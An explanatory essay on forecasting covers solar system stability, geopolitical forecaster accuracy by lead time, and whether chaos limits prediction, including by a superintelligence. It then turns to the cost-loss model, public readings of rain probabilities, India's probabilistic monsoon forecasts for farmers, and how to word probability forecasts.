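Most of these simulations treat the solar system as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars. Five of their 1,000 simulations with realistic sequences of passing stars lost at least one planet within five billion years, compared with one of 1,000 control runs. These counts are too small to estimate the odds reliably.

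The effect depended mostly on the strongest single encounter, so Kaib and Raymond focused on encounters so strong that they had only a 5% chance of happening in that time. Of 2,000 simulations that each included one, 11.3% lost a planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.56% chance that a passing star will destabilise the planets. This adds to the 0.8–1% risk from the planets' own chaos, raising the total by 50–80%.

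Internal instability usually takes billions of years to develop, but a close encounter with a passing star is about equally likely at any time. Kaib and Raymond therefore found that passing stars are the more likely cause of instability for the next 4–4.5 billion years. They estimate about a 0.2% chance that the Earth will be ejected or hit another planet. Pluto survived in every earlier simulation of this length, but they give it a 3.9% chance of being lost.

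Batygin, Fuller and Adams (2026), in *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss*, call the question of the inner planets' stability "statistically settled", with about a 1% chance of instability. That is fair for an isolated solar system, but the figure is closer to 1.5% when passing stars are included.

Their own study concerns the outer planets, which earlier work expected to stay stable for 10¹⁸ years if nothing disturbed them. As the Sun dies, it will shed nearly half its mass. If the mass leaves smoothly, the planets' orbits simply widen, but if it leaves in about 4,600 lumps, each giving the Sun a small kick in a random direction, the orbits drift at random. In 19 of 48 such simulations, planets had been ejected or violently scattered by the time the Sun became a white dwarf, the small remnant of a dead star. About 90% of the systems had broken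 up within another three billion years.

The result depends on the size of the lumps. When they were at least 300 times smaller, no more than about 2% of the simulated systems became unstable. Batygin and colleagues infer the larger size from the speeds of observed white dwarfs, but this relies on a recent theory of how dying stars lose mass. The forecast for Jupiter and its neighbours therefore depends less on chaos than on a process that earlier models left out.

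### Accuracy by lead time in geopolitical forecasting

For human affairs, the best evidence comes from tournaments in which people give probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and wars, then update them until the outcome is known. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2016) covers three years of one tournament, with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, so people can be fairly well calibrated even without a model.

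The most accurate participants in that tournament became known as superforecasters. Across all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to a finding quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports a similar gap between superforecasters and users of the company's public forecasting site. Just before a question resolved, the public's average error was about the same as the superforecasters' error 30 days before. The public's error at 30 days was larger than the superforecasters' at any lead time up to 300 days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result.

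In both comparisons, who made the forecast mattered more than several months of lead time. But it is hard to estimate from such data how fast skill declines, because questions still open 300 days before they resolve may differ in kind from those that last only a month. Forecasters also don't always know the lead time, since an event such as a resignation can settle a question early.

### Expert forecasts up to 25 years ahead

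In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, and published the results in 2005. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, or than simple extrapolation from base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell with lead time, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the type of event.

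A small part of that project involved forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last outcomes were known in 2022. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

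| Topic | Average Brier score, specialists | Average Brier score, others | Rise in score per year of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists were clearly better than the other group at forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, where errors also grew 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Both groups beat the base rates on borders, even though the base rates were calculated from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance.

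The Brier scores could have risen without any loss of skill. Forecasters were asked whether something would happen *within* 5, 10 or 25 years, so the base rate rises with lead time. A 1% annual risk, for example, adds up to 5% over five years and 22% over 25. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved yes after five years, but five had after 25. Someone who always forecast those frequencies would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, an increase of 0.08. The forecasters' scores rose by only about 0.04 over the same interval, so their skill on this topic seems to have increased relative to the base rate.

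This is weak evidence for long-range foresight in general. The five positive answers came from only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which counted in both years. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

### A music market run eight times

Researchers can rerun a small market, which they can't do with a country's history. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers split the rest at random into eight groups and showed them how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each group.

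Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and the outcome less predictable. A song could be a hit in one group and fail in another, even though both groups had the same songs and the same kinds of listener. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

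The eight groups resemble the members of an ensemble. Their results show that even a forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song could not have reliably named the winner. But the experiment doesn't demonstrate chaos, because the researchers did not start the groups from nearly identical states and measure whether the differences grew exponentially. Different people arrived in each group and made different early choices, which later participants copied.

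### What does not carry over from physics

Declining accuracy alone is not evidence of chaos. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 at random each day. A forecast of no change is typically wrong by 10 after 100 days, although nothing in the system amplifies small errors. If the forecaster's measurement of the starting value is also wrong by 1, the typical error after 100 days is 10.05, so a perfect measurement would hardly help. In a chaotic system with known laws, better measurements would keep forecasts accurate for longer.

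Weather and orbit researchers can separate these cases by running their equations from slightly different states. Geopolitics has no equations that anyone trusts enough for this test. It also has few comparable events, such as the three new nuclear powers, so forecasters can't easily use past errors to correct their probabilities.

People, unlike planets and storms, also react to forecasts. A credible warning that a country is about to build a nuclear weapon may lead other governments to prevent it, so an accurate forecast looks wrong afterwards. A credible warning that a bank will fail may cause the run that ruins it, which makes even a groundless forecast look right. Scoring such forecasts against the outcome therefore doesn't show how good they were at the time.

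### Does chaos limit every forecaster?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits any forecaster, including a superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics guarantees that some uncertainty always remains, chaos amplifies it, and more intelligence can't recover the lost information.

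*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a simple example. Each time a pinball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a bumper. The horizon formula gives a similar result for the planets on a longer timescale. Reducing the error in the Earth's position from 15 m to the width of an atom would add only about 130 million years to the forecast, even if nothing outside the model disturbed the planets.

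Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, unless those statistics also change unpredictably or depend on the starting state. They also write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but this applies to single forecasts, not to ensembles or weekly averages. Individual neurons in people can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strongest version of the claim "clearly false", because some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

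The most serious objection is that a limit on prediction isn't a limit on what someone can achieve. A reader commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that Heninger's calculation describes a table with no player. A real player can hit the ball again, so never needs to predict 12 bounces. Another reader, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos imposes limits but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

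The logistic map shows why control can be easier than prediction. A value of exactly 0.75 stays there forever, but if the value starts 0.001 away, the gap doubles at each step and is large after about eight steps. If someone can measure the value to within 0.001 at every step and shift it by up to 0.003, they can keep it within 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely without predicting more than one step ahead. The method requires frequent measurements and some influence over the system, so a pinball player can use it but an astronomer watching Mercury cannot.

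Heninger and Johnson are therefore right about detailed forecasts of systems that nobody can control, but they don't show how close human forecasters are to the limit of predictability. In geopolitics, superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead, which suggests that most people are well short of that limit.

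## Stating and using forecast probabilities

Someone who hears that there is a 30% chance of frost still has to decide whether to cover their plants. The right choice depends on the probability and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Forecasters usually know only the probability.

### The cost–loss model

Suppose that protection costs C and fully prevents a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the probability of the event is p, the average costs are

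protecting: C

not protecting: pL

Protecting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the user's *cost–loss ratio*. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* explains that users benefit most from a probability forecast if they take protective action whenever the probability exceeds this ratio.

A gardener and a builder get the same 30% forecast of frost, and each would lose £1,000 if it froze and they had not prepared. The gardener can cover the seedlings for £100, a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The builder can postpone laying concrete for £600, a ratio of 0.6.

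| User | Average cost of protecting | Average cost of not protecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener (C/L = 0.1) | £100 | £300 | Protect |
| Builder (C/L = 0.6) | £600 | £300 | Don't protect |

A forecaster who can say only "frost" or "no frost" will mislead either the builder or the gardener. If both act on the forecast, "frost" costs the builder an extra £300 on average, and "no frost" costs the gardener an extra £200. The same conflict arises whenever the probability of frost is between 10% and 60%.

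In this model, responding to a false alarm can be the right decision. Roulston and Smith apply the model to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. Each trip to help the shepherd boy costs the villagers C, and they lose L if a wolf comes while they stay at home. If C is a tenth of L, they should respond to any chance above 10%, so almost nine in ten of their trips could be wasted even if everyone judged well. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy may have mistakenly assumed the villagers were more rational than they were.

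### Who benefits from a yes-or-no forecast

Suppose a forecaster says "wet" on half of all days and "dry" on the rest. Rain follows 60% of the "wet" forecasts and 10% of the "dry" ones, so it rains on 35% of days. The table gives the average daily cost for three users who would each lose £1,000 if rain caught them unprotected.

| Cost of protection | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the forecast |
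|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50 | £350 | £75 |
| £300 | £300 | £350 | £200 |
| £800 | £800 | £350 | £450 |

Only the user who pays £300 for protection gains from the forecast. For the first user, a 10% risk is too high to leave unprotected, and for the last, a 60% risk is too low to justify spending £800. Both would do better to rely on climatology instead of the forecast.

ECMWF measures the gain as *potential economic value*, which is the forecast's saving over climatology divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. With a perfect forecast, the middle user would protect only on wet days, at an average cost of £105 a day. The value of the actual forecast is therefore (300 − 200)/(300 − 105), or 0.51.

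Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Decisions decisions* compares ECMWF's ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast. The single forecast had no value for users with high or low cost–loss ratios. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users. Adding a distribution of past errors to the single forecast improved it, but the ensemble was still better in the medium range.

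The model also gives the Brier score an economic meaning. Let α be a user's cost–loss ratio, and suppose that users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with perfect knowledge, acting on a stated probability p costs these users, as an average fraction of L,

if the event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − α) dα = (1 − p)²/2

if it doesn't: ∫₀ᵖ α dα = p²/2

Each of these is half the Brier penalty. But real users' cost-loss ratios aren't spread evenly. Someone who can cheaply prevent a very large loss has a ratio near zero, so their decision depends on differences between small probabilities, which hardly affect the Brier score.

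Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, points out two limiting assumptions of the model, that users can quantify every consequence and that they care only about the average cost. A family that one bad harvest would ruin should protect at a lower probability than C/L. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the model to losses that compound and to users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. In the extended model, the estimated value of a forecast is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding.

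### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

People need to know what a percentage refers to before they can use it. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities to choose the best and worst of three interpretations of that forecast: that it would rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these.

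About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the "days" interpretation. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, between a fifth and a third did, and the most common answer was "time". Some people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

Experience with such forecasts helped only slightly. Mass media in Amsterdam had reported rain probabilities since 1975, yet most people there still misread them. Across all participants, the share of their lives spent with probability forecasts correlated at 0.2 with choosing the right answer.

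These misunderstandings made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took one on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The confusion could matter more to someone planning a wedding that any rain would spoil, because under the "time" and "region" interpretations some rain is certain.

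The survey may also overstate the public's confusion. When a 2018 study by Juanchich and Sirota included "30% of simulations predict rain" as an answer option, the vast majority of participants chose correctly. That wording is easy to understand, but it describes the raw ensemble fraction, which can differ considerably from the corrected probability.

### Decisions with and without probabilities

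LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, give two reasons why probabilities might help the public, though some forecasters worry that they will cause confusion. People with different tolerances for risk could each make a suitable decision, and forecasts might earn more trust if the weather fell within the stated range.

Two psychologists published three experiments in 2012 on how people use forecasts to make decisions. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty for ice. They all saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, some saw advice on whether to salt, and some saw both.

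Participants with uncertainty estimates took precautions more often when they were needed and less often when they weren't. They also trusted the forecasts more. Participants who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate, and the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but combining it with an uncertainty estimate produced the best results.

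*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies of how people respond to probability information. In nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities, people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better. The version published in 2022, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that probabilities have these benefits if forecasters present them carefully.

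The evidence is less independent than it appears from the number of studies. Ripberger and colleagues cite fifteen papers for the advantage of probabilities, and Joslyn wrote or co-wrote at least eight of them. Ripberger and colleagues also note that experiments on numerical formats rarely use representative samples of the US population, and that researchers know relatively little about how different groups of people interpret probabilities. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most reviews of risk communication concern health, with a bias towards North America and Europe.

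Later findings are more mixed. *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public* (Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut, 2022) found that people responded to warnings the same way whether the probability was in words or numbers. It helped more to tell them how low the probability typically is when weather services issue a warning. A 10% chance of a destructive storm may sound negligible to someone who doesn't know that forecasters consider it high enough for a warning.

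*Weathering Climate Change* tested farmers with games in which better decisions earned more money. After false alarms, farmers did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service. Brief training in probability had little effect on their decisions. So even people who receive probabilities can treat a false alarm as a sign of a bad forecast.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers

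In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states probability forecasts of when the monsoon would start. Farmers who sow at the first rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, and the expected length of the season affects which crops farmers choose. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe how they designed the forecasts.

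The cost–loss model explains the choice of probabilities. A 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start may be too risky for a family that depends entirely on its crops, but acceptable to one with another income. No single instruction suits both, and the forecaster doesn't know which family is reading the message.

In these forecasts, the monsoon starts on the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least the normal rainfall for such a spell, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Farmers in focus groups generally didn't regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so Aitken and colleagues counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south. The system gave the probability that the monsoon would start in each of the next four weeks, and the probability that it would start later.

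The base rate also had to change during the season, because farmers can see for themselves that the rains haven't started. If P(week) is the historical chance that the monsoon starts in a given week, the updated chance is

P(week | not started yet) = P(week) / P(not started yet)

In one area of central India, the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. If it hasn't started by 26 June, the chance for that week rises to 42%, which implies that it starts after that date in about one year in five. A forecast of 30% would then be worse than the estimate a well-informed farmer already had, even though it is well above 9%.

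The final system combined this changing base rate with rainfall forecasts from two machine-learning models, AIFS and NeuralGCM. They were among the six models that *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested on monsoon onset. Beyond the first week, neither model was good enough to use without the base rate. In tests on 2000–2024, the combined forecast's Brier score at one week was about 15% better than the changing base rate's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted out to four weeks.

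The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of ordinary climatology, which did badly that year. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started, by the study's definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these cases out of the score because the model did not cause the delay in sending messages, but farmers there got no useful warning.

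Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages. PxD (2025) reports that it tested several rounds of wording with farmers and that the ministry sent weekly updates by text message.

### Measuring decisions instead of harvests

Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should check whether farmers changed their decisions, not whether they earned more that season. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of flood and no flood comes, farmers who rightly took precautions will have spent money for nothing. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because all the farmers experience the same season.

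Even over many seasons, average income can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value. In an example from the paper, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Without a forecast, the farmer is better off not insuring, and earns 90 on average. If a forecast identifies the one year in five when the chance of drought is 50%, and the farmer insures only in those years, average income falls slightly, to 89.7. But if benefit is measured as the square root of income, so that each extra unit matters less, the average benefit rises from 9.0 to 9.3.

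A farmer's changed decision is evidence that forecasts help only if the forecasts are calibrated, include what farmers already know, and reach farmers who understand them. Someone who misreads a 30% chance as a certainty may also change plans, so evaluators need to test whether farmers understand the forecasts.

In Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers surveyed by phone said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. The survey had no comparison group. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised trial in Odisha that compared 1,007 farmers in areas that received voice calls and text messages with 1,051 in areas that received only texts. Both groups received the forecast, so the trial can show the effect of adding calls but not of the forecast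 itself. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, lists planting dates, crop choice and understanding of probability among the outcomes, but neither this registry entry nor PxD's gives results.

Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded PxD and co-wrote the forecasting paper, has said such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. The 2025 surveys don't test that figure.

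### How to word a forecast

The table applies five rules to typical forecasts. Most of the numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the event, area and period | There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. | There is a 30% chance of at least 1 mm of rain at Greenwich between 6 am and 6 pm tomorrow. |
| Give a number with any verbal term | Thunderstorms are possible this evening. | There is a low chance (20–30%) of a thunderstorm in the city this evening. |
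| State the base rate | There is a 50% chance of rain on 20 March. | There is a 50% chance of rain on 20 March, about twice the usual chance for a March day. |
| Be less specific at longer lead times | It will rain on the afternoon of 20 March (issued three weeks ahead). | There is a 40% chance that 17–23 March will be unusually wet, compared with the normal 33%. |
| Update as evidence arrives | We now expect frost tonight. | The chance of frost tonight has risen from 20% this morning to 45%, because skies are clearing early. |

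The probability of an event can depend heavily on the area and period the forecast covers. If each of ten towns has an independent 10% chance of a shower, the chance of a shower in at least one of them is 65%. Likewise, a 10% daily chance becomes 52% over a week if the days are independent. Even specialists can confuse the chance of rain at one place with the chance of rain somewhere in an area. The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the chance at any given point, but Ripberger and colleagues describe the accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area".

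Verbal probability terms are unreliable because their meaning depends on the event. According to Ripberger and colleagues, someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, warn that assigning a numerical range to a word doesn't make it precise. The number should therefore be in the sentence itself, not only in a glossary. Ripberger and colleagues advise putting it first when accuracy matters most.

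Forecasters can replace a point forecast of temperature with a range and the chance that the temperature will fall within it. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes Joslyn's example of a forecast high of 53 °F, which is the middle of a range of perhaps 49 to 56 °F.

In an earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana, the forecast was that the monsoon was "likely to start over Telangana between June 11th and June 19th", according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Tests on the previous fifty years suggested that this kind of forecast was right about 73% of the time, so "likely (about 73%)" would have been clearer.

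The base rate helps people judge whether a forecast probability is high. It also shows how much the forecast adds, which matters more at longer lead times, as the probabilities move towards the base rate. Three months ahead, the best forecast of rain on 20 March may be the base rate. Three weeks ahead, a forecaster may be able to improve on the base rate for the week as a whole, and five days ahead for the day itself. By the evening before, the forecaster may be able to name the hours when rain is most likely.

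Forecast updates should include both the new probability and the old one. Ripberger and colleagues found that a "moderate" risk worries people more if it was previously "low" than if it was previously "high". Giving the reason for the change shows that new evidence has arrived and that the earlier forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### False certainty and needless vagueness

Forecasters can mislead by sounding too sure or not sure enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flood that would cost a factory £1 million, and £1,000 of sandbags would prevent the damage. If a forecaster rounds the risk down to "no flood" and the owner skips the sandbags, the owner saves £1,000 but faces an expected loss of £10,000.

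Vague forecasts can also lead people to make poor decisions about protection. Suppose the chance of a frost is 99%, and a grower can spend £900 to avoid losing £1,000. Protecting the crop is worthwhile, because the average loss without protection is £990. But a grower who hears only that frost is "likely", and takes this to mean 75%, won't protect it. Conversely, hearing "we can't rule out a flood" may frighten the factory owner into buying sandbags when the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the average loss is only £100.

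A forecaster who says, out of caution, that July "may" be warmer than January in London is being inaccurate. Similarly, "El Niño could last into the new year" understates WMO's November 2026 forecast, which is better stated as "El Niño is almost certain (nearly 100%) to last through January–March 2027". A figure like 99% needs support from a long record of similar forecasts or from well-tested physics, not just agreement among the runs of one model.

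### Does the public want a plain answer?

Many people would rather hear whether to take an umbrella than think about percentages. A meteorologist in Italy told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists there turned percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain". Too much detail can overwhelm people, and Ripberger and colleagues found that maps without probabilities sometimes prompted more protective action.

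However, several studies in the same review found that most people assume a forecast is uncertain even when it gives a single value. Without a probability, they have to guess how uncertain it is, and may guess poorly.

People in the road-salting experiments did best when they had both advice and an uncertainty estimate, which suggests including both in a forecast. A forecaster could write, "There is a 30% chance of frost tonight. Cover seedlings if that is easy to do." A gardener could then follow the advice, and a builder could use the probability to make a different decision.

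Advice without a probability works best when nearly everyone has a similar cost–loss ratio. Leaving the path of a deadly flood does people far less harm than staying could, so the same evacuation order suits almost everyone there. Officials still need the probability of a flood to decide when to issue the order.
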